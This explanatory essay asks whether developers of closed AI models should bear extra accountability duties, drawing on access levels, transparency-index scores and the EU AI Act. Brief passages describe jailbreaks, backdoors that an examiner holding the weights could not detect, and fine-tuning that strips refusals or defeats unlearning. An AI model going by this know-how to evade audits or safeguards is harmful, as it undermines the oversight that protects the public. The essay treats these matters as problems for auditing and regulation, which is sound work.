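# Extra accountability duties for developers of closed AI models

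## What makes an AI model closed, and what outsiders cannot check

An AI model is closed if its developer does not publish its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to a user's input. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed. Anyone can send them questions, usually for a fee, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. Only the developer and its chosen partners can run a copy of the model or examine its internal workings.

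Developers of closed AI models make claims about how well their models score on tests, how safely they behave and what went into their training. Customers and governments rely on those claims but have limited means of checking them. This has led to proposals for extra accountability duties, which would legally require developers who keep their models closed to disclose information, admit outside examiners or answer for harm. The case for any such duty depends on what the developer withholds and how much outsiders can find out anyway.

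### The parts of a model

An AI model has several parts, and its developer can publish or withhold each one separately. For this reason, *Unbundling AI Openness*, a draft law article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, objects to treating models as simply "open" or "closed".

Training data is the text, code, images and human feedback the model learns from. The architecture is the structure that turns an input into an output, and the training code specifies how to adjust the weights. Safety filters screen requests to the finished model and its answers. Two kinds of records also matter for oversight. Evaluation results come from the developer's own tests, and usage records show what people do with the model and what goes wrong.

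*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts current models by whether their weights, data and training pipeline are public. The weights and pipeline of Spain's ALIA are public, but its data is not. Nvidia publishes most of the data behind Nemotron 3 and withholds the portion it has no right to redistribute. The paper found no notable model with private weights whose developer publishes the data or the pipeline. Private weights are therefore a fair sign that the data and pipeline are private too, but published weights reveal little about whether the data is public.

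### From open-source to never released

| Form of release | What outsiders can obtain | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open-source | Weights, code and training data (or a full account of the data), under a licence allowing free use, study, change and sharing | Apertus 1.5, from Switzerland |
| Open-weight | Weights to download; data and code may stay secret | Kimi K3, from China |
| Interface-only | Answers, through a channel the developer controls | Anthropic's Claude Fable |
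| Never released | Nothing | No public name |

How the law should define "open-source" is a separate dispute. The open-weight category matters more than it once did because open-weight models no longer trail far behind the best models. Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models when it appeared in summer 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

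Some models fall between the last two rows. The Next Web reports that under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models, but not their weights, so that they can find and fix security flaws. Models in the last row have no product names, since the public learns of them only if the developer mentions them. Every interface-only model belongs in that row between the end of training and its launch, when the developer can already use it for its own work.

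### Black-box and white-box access

Black-box access, which is what a paying customer has, means being able only to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access means being able to inspect the model's weights and internal computations. A regulator usually starts with black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as an external regulator who is called in after an incident and needs the developer's cooperation to see anything beyond inputs and outputs.

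Papers define levels of access to a model differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), "grey-box" access covers a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word. In *AI Forensics*, the same term covers logs, standing instructions and records of the model's actions, with no view of the internals. *AI Forensics* includes training data in "white-box" access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data, source code and internal documents into a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. A statute that granted inspectors "white-box access" without defining the term could be read as either including or excluding the training data, so drafters would do better to list the items it covers.

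### Three claims, tested from outside

Suppose the developer of an interface-only model announces that it did not train the model on the questions in a well-known test, that the model refuses dangerous requests, and that the model has not changed since last month.

The claim about test questions matters because a model trained on the questions can score well from memory. An outsider can try to make the model recite them. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI tried this on its own and competitors' models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from public code repositories. For each problem, OpenAI had one of its models question another OpenAI model, a Claude model and a Gemini model for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the official solution or exact details of the problem statement for at least some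 tasks. Given only a task's identification number, the Gemini model supplied the correct fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

Black-box access can prove that a model has seen a test, but not that it hasn't. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) concludes that whether a closed model was trained on a test should often be recorded as "unknown". A common alternative to testing for recitation is to reword the questions and see whether the score drops. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) measured how much this misses by training four small models on leaked test items. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on the leaked wording and by 19 on rewordings the models had never seen, so comparing the two shows a gain of only about 6 points. The paper estimates that roughly three quarters of the effect stays hidden, with a margin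 of error running from half to all of it. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes how test-makers can mark a dataset before release so that an auditor can later detect training on it through an ordinary chat interface, but this doesn't help with tests already in circulation.

Searching a model's training data for the test questions would come close to settling whether the model had seen them. The weights would not settle it, so someone who downloads an open-weight model with secret training data is hardly better placed to check than a customer of a closed one. Even if a developer publishes the data, nobody can easily show that it is the data the developer used. Repeating the training on the same data gives slightly different weights, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy,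 Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed that obstacle by fixing the order of every operation, so anyone can now replay a step of their model's training and compare the result bit for bit. Their model has 1.6 billion weights, and Zingg and colleagues judge that this kind of verification is not yet practical for the largest models.

Refusals are easier to test, because an outsider can send dangerous requests and read the replies. A single compliant answer disproves a claim that the model always refuses, but even a thousand refusals don't prove it, because a request can be phrased in endless ways. *Expanding External Access* notes that results also depend on how skilled the tester is at drawing out the model's behaviour. Black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (phrasings that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger). On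 a closed model, the tester may also be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the weights or from a filter around them, which the developer could quickly change.

White-box access makes for a stronger search. A tester who can see the internal computations can work out which changes to a prompt push the model towards complying, and according to Zingg and colleagues such attacks can outperform the best black-box ones. It still does not deliver proof. Theoretical work that they review shows that a developer could plant a backdoor which even an examiner holding the weights could not detect. More access buys more confidence here, but no amount of it buys certainty. (Experiments comparing the levels of access belong with the question of what auditors should get.)

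A developer's claim that a closed model has not changed since last month may be the easiest for outsiders to check, provided somebody was already monitoring the model then. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks in 2025, though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one Claude model, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method for detecting changes relies on near-ties. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and at its most predictable setting it picks the highest scorer. For most prompts the same token wins every time, but for a few, two tokens score almost equally and the answer flips between them from one query to the next. A very small change to the weights breaks the tie and stops the flipping. An outsider can therefore collect a handful of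 such prompts, record the mix of answers, and repeat the prompts later to see whether the mix has changed.

Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 interfaces and found lasting changes in eight. A hosting company's public change log confirmed one of them: the company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different model. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per interface per year. But the team tested only cheap services, not expensive flagship models, and the method fails when a provider hides the model's reasoning, because testers can't see the first word it generates. Detecting a change also doesn't show what changed or whether it did any harm. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check that an interface serves the genuine model, but the tester needs an authentic copy for comparison,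 and no outsider has one for a closed model.

An inspector with white-box access could compare the model's weights on two dates, but would also need evidence that the public interface runs those weights. The inspector would have to examine the filters and standing instructions too, because they can change the model's behaviour while the weights stay the same.

### Openness and transparency

Openness means that others can obtain the model, while transparency means that the developer tells people how it made the model and what it found when testing it. Many writers, including Zingg and colleagues, use the words interchangeably, but they are different things for a legislator to ask for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "transparency" to mean disclosure, beginning with requirements that companies publish information, and pairs it with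 independent checking under the motto "trust but verify".

Releasing a model's weights and disclosing how it was made are separate choices. Many open-weight models come with little information about their data, while a company could keep its weights private and still publish a long description of its sources, methods and test results. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what developers disclose, measures only the description. Because that description is the developer's own claim, its value to the public depends on whether somebody can check it against the records.

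### Why developers stay closed

The most obvious reason to keep a model closed is revenue. Once the weights are public, any company with enough computers can sell access to the model, and competition pushes the price down. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, because data and training methods are expensive to assemble and a rival could copy them. Keeping the data secret also limits legal risk, since a copyright holder can search a published dataset for their own work and sue over what they find. Zingg and colleagues link that risk to a decline in the publication of training data.

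Publishing a model's weights also makes misuse harder to prevent. A developer that runs its own interface can monitor users, filter answers and cut off an account. It loses these controls when it publishes the weights, and it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Anyone with the weights can also cheaply remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training. In the position Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the example of a capable model that might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years.

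Critics see this as a commercial argument. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that closed-model companies stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of their open-weight competitors, and Amodei has had to deny that Anthropic wants to shield its business. The danger and the commercial interest can both be real. Legislators can more usefully ask which parts of a model each reason for secrecy covers than try to settle anyone's motives. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold weights, some reason to withhold the details of filters, and a much weaker reason to withhold the sources of training data. Trade secrecy covers more, including data and methods, but a developer can still show secrets to an examiner under a confidentiality agreement.

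### Closed-specific and neutral duties

A closed-specific duty is a legal duty that applies because a model is closed, or that exempts open models. A neutral duty applies to both open and closed models, usually because of what a model can do, how large it is or how many people use it.

Most thresholds under discussion do not formally distinguish between open and closed models. Bommasani and colleagues consider training compute and the number of users, neither of which depends on who holds the weights. According to the summary *Anthropic's position on open-weights models (2026)*, Anthropic called in July for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The European Union's AI Act does treat open and closed models somewhat differently, because it lightens some obligations for models under an open-source licence. Zingg and colleagues worry that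 open models may get less scrutiny as a result.

If a duty to disclose whether test questions were in the training data covered only closed models, it would miss every open-weight model with secret data, whose users are equally unable to check. People who run their own copy of a model do not need a duty to announce changes, but customers of a company that hosts an open-weight model do, as the redirected Mistral requests show. That duty should therefore apply to anyone who serves a model through an interface, whether or not the model's weights are public.

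## Whether being closed justifies extra duties

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, asked for public comment on the risks, benefits and possible regulation of powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) replied on behalf of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group in Washington. They argued that closed models should be held to a higher standard than open ones, and that keeping a system closed should bring "additional responsibilities and oversight".

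The 20-page filing discusses the idea in two short passages and describes only one mechanism in any detail, a certification scheme that would affect liability. The passages combine claims about lost scrutiny, incentives and fairness. These claims support different duties, so a legislator could accept one and reject the others.

### Replacing lost scrutiny

When a model's weights are public, researchers, journalists and regulators can test it without asking the developer, and they may find errors or biases that the developer missed or kept quiet about. Closed models get much less of this scrutiny. Garcia and colleagues added that in 2024 closed models faced no binding testing or accountability standards, so openness was the only kind of transparency that was accountable to the public. On this view, a developer who keeps a model closed removes the only check on it and therefore owes the public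 another.

The point about the law has weakened since then. The European Union and California have both passed laws requiring transparency about the risks of the most advanced models, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes.

The point about scrutiny still holds, but its scope is limited, because developers can publish a model's weights and keep its training data secret. Garcia and colleagues likened releasing weights alone to giving away freeware, which people may run but whose source code they can't read. They wrote that access to the training and test data, or at least detailed information about it, was perhaps the most important part of openness. By that standard, most open-weight developers escape scrutiny too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, and none came with the account of training data that the Open Source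 Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had little reason to find against them.

Outsiders also need the resources to examine a model. In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. These requirements mean that mostly well-funded attackers could misuse such models, but they also keep out well-meaning auditors.

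The remaining argument is narrow but sound. Unlike an open-weight developer, a closed developer prevents outsiders from examining the weights without permission. A duty to admit examiners would partly replace that access, and it would apply to closed developers because they are closed. The argument can't support a duty to describe the training data, because publishing the weights would not provide that description either.

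### Rewarding openness

Garcia and colleagues also wanted policy to reward every step a developer takes towards openness. Duties that apply only to closed developers would make publishing more attractive. This argument would hold even if closed models were perfectly safe, because it concerns developers' future choices rather than faults in their current models.

The weakness of rewarding openness is that the obvious reward in an accountability law is an exemption, and exemptions can deprive the public of information. Excusing open-weight developers from describing a model's architecture withholds very little, because people who download the model can see how it is built. But if developers are also excused from describing the training data, users get no description of it from anyone. The exemption therefore has to match what the developer has published. A law that treated downloadable weights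 as full openness would reward developers who release a model without disclosing its training data, much as freeware is released without its source code.

An incentive to publish also applies to models that perhaps should stay private. Garcia and colleagues guarded against this by asking for as much openness as is responsible, with regard for privacy and security. A flat exemption has no such limit. If a legislature sets the reward too high and a developer releases a dangerous model as a result, the weights can't be recalled even if the legislature repeals the exemption.

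### Profiting from secrecy

The fairness claim is that developers who keep their systems closed to earn more money must take more responsibility for them. As Garcia and colleagues worded it, the duty depends on motive. A company that closed its model for fear of misuse would owe less than one that did so for revenue, even though outsiders can check neither model. Most companies have both motives, so no regulator could apply this test. Developers who release their models also seek commercial gain. Alibaba and Meta publish weights and earn their money from cloud services and online platforms.

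If the concern is commercial gain, the law can measure it directly. Garcia and colleagues listed suitable measures in another part of their filing: whether the developer is working commercially, how much computing power it can use, and the size of the company deploying the model, by users or market value. Duties based on any of these would be neutral between open and closed models.

Control is a better ground for the same intuition. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see what users do with it, and Tse and colleagues add that any later fix reaches only downstream developers who choose to install it. It makes sense to demand usage records and incident reports from whoever has them. Often that is a closed developer, but it may be a cloud company hosting somebody else's open-weight model. This duty, like the duty to announce changes to a model, should therefore fall on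 whoever runs the interface.

### The same rules for everyone

Other groups told NTIA to treat open and closed developers alike, though they disagreed about how much to ask of them. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, urged the government not to restrict open models, arguing that restrictions would slow innovation without reducing the risks. According to ITIF's *Public Interest Group Offers New Liability Regime for Closed AI Foundation Models*, the Center wanted policymakers to "neither penalize nor favor open models over closed models". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also wanted NTIA to stay "agnostic". The ITIF report notes that Google, Microsoft and Meta all support the Center. Those companies have backed both closed and open models, so they may care more about keeping the rules light for both than about which the law favours.

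Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, a group that works for equitable access to technology, called for more rules that apply equally to open and closed models. These would require meaningful transparency and accountability from all foundation models, their term for large general-purpose models. They think the benefits of open models outweigh the risks, and they object to sorting models into open and closed on practical grounds. Like Nobel and colleagues, they point out that a model may be open in some respects and closed in others.

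They illustrated the difficulty with a simplified table of four degrees of openness. They put Llama, from Meta, and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, in the top row, for models that combine published weights with transparency about sources and training. They added in a footnote that the difficulty of placing even these two showed why regulation should not depend on such distinctions. ITIF's report on the same round of comments supports their point, since it described Llama 2 as not truly open-source because Meta had not revealed its training data.

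Public Knowledge has an answer to the difficulty of ranking models by openness. Garcia and colleagues also treat openness as a spectrum, and they want responsibility to vary with a developer's resources and risks as well as its openness. A model's overall place on the spectrum may be hard to determine, but anyone can check whether its weights are available to download or whether its developer has published a list of data sources. A law can therefore tie each duty to something specific the developer has not released, without ranking the models.

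A duty worded identically for all developers can still affect open and closed developers differently. Suppose a law requires every developer of a highly capable model to let qualified outsiders examine the weights. Open-weight developers have already complied by publishing them, so the duty would fall almost entirely on closed developers, who would have to arrange secure access. If the law instead required every developer to monitor users and block dangerous requests, closed developers could comply through their interfaces, but open-weight developers could not once other people were running the model. That duty would amount to a ban on publishing weights. To know whom a duty burdens, drafters have to ask how each kind of developer would comply.

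### Stricter rules for open weights

Others think the extra duties belong on open-weight models instead, because nobody can recall them and anyone with some skill can remove their safeguards. Tse and colleagues make this case in detail. Their framework is guidance for developers rather than a draft law. It is somewhat more persuasive as an admission against interest, since Z.AI publishes the weights of its own GLM models.

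They judge a release by four things: the settings in which people will run the model, who might misuse it, what dangerous things it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together outweigh society's ability to withstand the harm. Publishing the weights increases the risk from settings and users, because the model can run anywhere and the developer cannot control who uses it. Unskilled users don't need to defeat the safeguards themselves, because a professional team can remove them and publish the altered model.

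Publishing a model's weights also changes how testers should measure its capabilities. Tse and colleagues would assess a closed model as customers use it, with its filters and monitoring in place, and an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it with further training. Evidence on safeguards supports their caution, because fine-tuning defeats more than a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading versions of "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts better, though a user can still supply the missing information later. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

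Defenders of open models reply that regulators should count only the marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds beyond what closed models and the internet already pose. Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute urged NTIA to use this test. Tse and colleagues accept it, and recommend light measures for open-weight models well below the closed frontier and the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for any that surpass it. But they also warn that small additions of risk can accumulate over a series of releases that each looked acceptable at the time.

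The reply has become somewhat weaker as open models have improved. Mozilla estimates that they trail closed models by about four months on average, so the leading open models no longer qualify for the lightest treatment. The short lag also means that withholding one model's weights gives defenders little extra time if a competitor soon publishes an equally capable model. Mozilla also reports that the US government considered banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

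Proponents of stricter rules on open weights also acknowledge limits to their case. Tse and colleagues left loss of control (an AI system escaping human direction) and systemic risks off their list because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes either worse. Their argument therefore covers misuse and accidents, and gives no reason to worry less about how a powerful closed model behaves inside the company that built it.

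The controls on closed models are a reason to check those models more closely. Tse and colleagues allow closed models a higher danger threshold because filters, monitoring and account bans reduce some of the risk, but they note that this assumes effective internal governance. Outsiders can see little of that governance, and the controls sometimes fail. For example, customers can override a closed model's safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. If a closed developer is to get credit for its controls, it should have to show somebody that they work. Open-weight developers don't need to show this because they cannot claim the same credit.

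The two camps worry about different failures, and a legislator can address both. Developers should face demanding tests before they publish a model's weights, because nobody can undo publication. A closed developer's safeguards are hidden and can change at any time, so examiners need to inspect them before launch and again afterwards.

### Measuring who discloses more

Public Knowledge's case would be stronger if closed developers consistently disclosed less than open ones. The main evidence on this comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford-led academic researchers published in October 2023, May 2024 and, most recently, December 2025.

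*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on the flagship model each had in May 2025. The models from AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta had public weights, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer and xAI kept theirs private.

A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, abilities and risks, and the remaining 36 cover its use and supervision after release. To satisfy one indicator, for example, a company must disclose its five largest sources of licensed data. For another, it must have measured and disclosed the overlap between its training data and its test questions.

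Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two team members then scored every indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. After seeing its initial scores, each company could correct the record or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

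The mean score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The last two figures are hard to compare, so the drop may not mean that companies became much less transparent. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators for 2025, altered 36 and kept only nine unchanged. They also scored a different set of companies, including four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged about 22.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists nine companies that appear in both 2024 and 2025. Their scores fell by only five or six points on average, but some rose or fell much more. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Some companies withdrew information. By 2025, OpenAI had stopped naming its computing provider and AI21 Labs had stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

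### What publishing the weights explains

Open developers averaged 50.0 points in 2025 and closed developers 34.9, but the median was higher for closed developers (37) than for open ones (32). IBM and AI21 Labs account for the open group's higher average. They averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues call arguably the most prominent open developers, averaged 30. (One passage of the paper gives 82.5 and 25.3, but the published company scores fit 81 and 30.) Without IBM, the open average drops to 39, about four points above the closed one. Writer, a closed developer that sells to businesses, had the second-highest score overall, 72.

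Scores on particular subjects are more useful to a legislator than total scores. The table gives the average total score of the companies in each group and the average percentage of indicators they satisfied on four subjects.

| Developers | Weights | Total score | How they obtained data | Model's design | Risks | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, AI21 Labs | Public | 81 | 96% | 88% | 80% | 86% |
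| DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | Public | 30 | 22% | 75% | 13% | 10% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Private | 40 | 21% | 6% | 45% | 57% |
| Writer | Private | 72 | 58% | 75% | 40% | 86% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | Private | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The open companies DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba disclose far more about their models' design than the four large closed developers in the row below, though anyone could learn much of this from the download. The two groups disclose almost the same amount about how they obtained their data. The closed companies disclose several times as much about risks and about monitoring after release, which includes incident reporting and protection for outside researchers. None of the 13 companies disclosed the overlap between its training data and its test questions.

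These figures weaken the case for exempting open-weight developers from a duty to describe training data. The exemption would cover three influential companies that disclose about as little on the subject as their closed rivals. The case for exempting open-weight developers from reporting on risk is even weaker, because that is where the same three companies compare worst with their closed rivals. A duty that applies only to closed developers makes the most sense for disclosures about the model's design, although a duty on all developers would burden much the same companies, because open-weight developers already meet most of it.

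A company's customers seem to matter more than its release strategy. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) average 68. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers average 30, with little difference between the open developers (29) and the closed ones (31). Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk of any model they build into a product. Consumers have less use for a list of data sources and less power to demand one. If that explanation is right, the public most needs a disclosure law where a model's users cannot bargain for information.

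Thirteen companies are too few for a firm statistical conclusion. If Mistral counted as open, the gap between the averages would shrink from 15 points to seven. It counts as closed because it kept its 2025 flagship model private, although it has published the weights of other models. Ten of the 23 companies the researchers approached did not take part, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. The researchers also excluded universities and non-profit developers, some of which release their data and code along with their weights. The index therefore compares closed companies mostly with open-weight ones and does not measure how transparent fully open-source developers are.

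### What the scores leave out

Points on the index are based only on developers' own claims. A company that lacks a piece of information can still earn the point by saying so and naming the party that has it. This is fair to a developer that rents its computers, but the public doesn't learn how much energy they used. Every indicator also counts equally, so publishing an organisation chart earns as much credit as publishing a risk evaluation.

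The scores also don't measure whether anyone uses the information. A regulator might read a risk evaluation and order a change, or nobody might read it. Wan and colleagues did not try to measure whether companies with higher scores cause less harm, and IBM's 95 points are not evidence that its model is safer than one that scored 14. A legislator who wants disclosure to reduce harm also has to decide who will read the information and what that person can do about it.

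The index also gives little credit for what outsiders discover on their own. Researchers can download DeepSeek's model and probe its internals for faults that the company never documented, but this does not change DeepSeek's score. The index undermines the assumption that closed developers tell the public less. It does not measure how much harder their claims are to check, so it does not refute the narrow version of Public Knowledge's argument.

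The scores also date from mid-2025, before the European Union's law could have had much effect. The law's obligations for these developers began to apply in August 2025, and penalties followed a year later. One obligation requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which Wan and colleagues expect to raise scores from the 2026 edition onwards. This will be a useful test, because the best-known open developers disclosed as little about their data as the large closed ones when disclosure was voluntary.

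## Drawing the legal line between open and closed

A legislature can impose a duty only on developers of closed models by defining a closed model and attaching the duty to it, or by imposing the duty on every developer and exempting those whose models are open. The European Union's AI Act takes the second approach. It never defines a closed model, and its duties specific to closed models are the ones from which open models are exempt.

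How the law is drafted affects who bears the risk when a model is only partly open. If the law exempts open models, the developer has to comply unless it can show that it meets the conditions for the exemption. If the law were instead written to cover closed models, the regulator would have to show that the model was closed, and a developer could try to avoid the duties by publishing a little more.

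### What the EU exemption covers

*Article 53* of the AI Act puts four duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Such a model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The company must write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request, inform businesses that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 also requires a company based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

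Developers of qualifying open models do not have to write the technical documentation, inform downstream businesses or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training-data summary because, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the data. In the 2025 transparency index, the best-known open developers disclosed as little about their data as their large closed rivals, which supports keeping these two requirements.

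The reasoning applies less well to the three duties that open developers escape. Documenting the architecture of a downloadable model adds little, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the documentation must also cover the training process, the computing resources and the energy consumed. It must also include the results of the developer's evaluations, and nobody can learn any of this from the weights alone.

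The duty to inform downstream businesses is easier to give up, since an open developer must publish much of the same information to qualify. The duty to appoint a representative is unrelated to transparency. Article 54 lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, deal with the representative instead of the developer, and without one the Office has to pursue an overseas developer directly.

The Commission also justifies the exemption by arguing that open models help research and economic growth. This is a reason to reward openness, and it can hold even where the regulator loses information. But the duties that apply only to closed models do not replace public scrutiny. Developers give the documentation to officials who ask for it and the other information to business customers, so journalists and independent researchers receive neither.

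### Licence, publication and payment

To qualify as open, a developer must meet conditions on the licence, what it publishes and how it makes money. The Commission's guidelines are its own interpretation of the Act, and it will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

To count as open, a model must have a licence that lets people obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify if, for example, it allows only research, forbids people to pass the model on, or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get an extra licence. A developer may ask for credit and may require people who distribute altered versions to use the same terms. It may also verify who downloads the model, provided it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

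The guidelines are less clear about safety terms. One passage allows no limits on use beyond those about attribution and redistribution. A later passage allows proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer with a long list of forbidden uses can't be certain that its licence qualifies.

The developer must also publish the weights, information about the architecture and information about use. Information about use includes the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a business needs to build it into a product. The list does not include training code or training data. *Open Source and AI*, by the French open-source consultancy inno3, calls this a minimalist definition because it guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical chance of reproducing the model. The Act therefore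 treats open-weight models with secret data as open source, as long as the licence is free.

Finally, the developer may not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. Making the model free for academic use but not for commercial use counts as charging, as does hosting it only on a platform that costs money or shows advertisements. The developer may charge for optional extras, such as technical support or a premium version. The Commission treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the data serves only the model's security. Some developers ask for a name and email address before a download, and they could lose the exemption for doing so.

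The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change these rules. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed rules for high-risk systems, added prohibitions and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The official text of Article 53 shows no change to the exemption. ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, had wanted relief from the rules on general-purpose models, but its *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) lists this among the requests that failed.

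### Five releases under the conditions

The table applies the guidelines to five releases, from a fully open-source model to one that only selected organisations can use. Its classifications are interpretations of the published terms, not rulings by the Commission.

| Release | Licence | Weights | Charging | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | Apache 2.0, a standard free licence | Public, with data and code | None | Yes |
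| Llama 4 (Meta) | Extra licence needed above 700 million monthly users | Public | None for most users | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | MIT, a standard free licence | Public; data secret | Optional paid hosting | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | No right to copy or modify | Private | Paid interface | No |
| Project Glasswing models (Anthropic) | No right to copy or modify | Private; vetted users only | Irrelevant, since the other conditions fail | No |

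Olmo 3 meets every condition, but the exemption also depends on how much computation was used to train it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of data. Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights and was trained on roughly six trillion tokens, which gives about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. That is above the 10^23 operations beyond which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose, and below the 10^25 beyond which the exemption normally ends.

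DeepSeek-V3.1 gets the same treatment although its training data is secret. DeepSeek sells access through its own interface, but customers can download the weights and run them elsewhere, so the paid service is optional. The model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at about a third of the 10^25 limit. DeepSeek therefore has no duty to document its evaluations for the AI Office, even though it was among the open developers that disclosed least about risks in the 2025 transparency index.

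Llama 4 doesn't qualify as open because of its licence. The clause about 700 million users affects only a handful of the world's largest companies, and it doesn't stop a researcher from examining the weights. But Meta's terms also bar companies based in the EU from using the model, which conflicts with the rule against discriminating by country, although Europeans may use products built on it. Meta must therefore provide the documentation that DeepSeek is exempt from providing. Because Llama 4 came out in April 2025, the transition rules described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) give Meta until August 2027 to comply.

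Outsiders can check Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 about equally well, but only Llama 4's developer, Meta, has to write documentation, because the Act separates freely licensed models from all others. That distinction makes sense as a reward for sharing, but much less sense as a way to replace lost scrutiny.

The two Anthropic cases are simpler. A developer may verify the people who download an open model, but a model is not open if the developer chooses a few organisations to use it and keeps the weights from them. The Act can still apply to a model with few customers, because it covers supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of business, paid or free. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company uses only internally may also come under the Act, though on different grounds.

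### Where the exemption ends

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so notice may be due before training begins. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply equally to open and closed models, and open models that pose systemic risk also lose their exemption from the documentation rules.

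A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards. The European Commission considers that a model with filters and monitoring still poses the risks, which the developer must keep managing. This makes the test neutral between open and closed models in practice as well as in wording, because a closed developer could otherwise rely on controls that an open-weight developer gives up at release. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.

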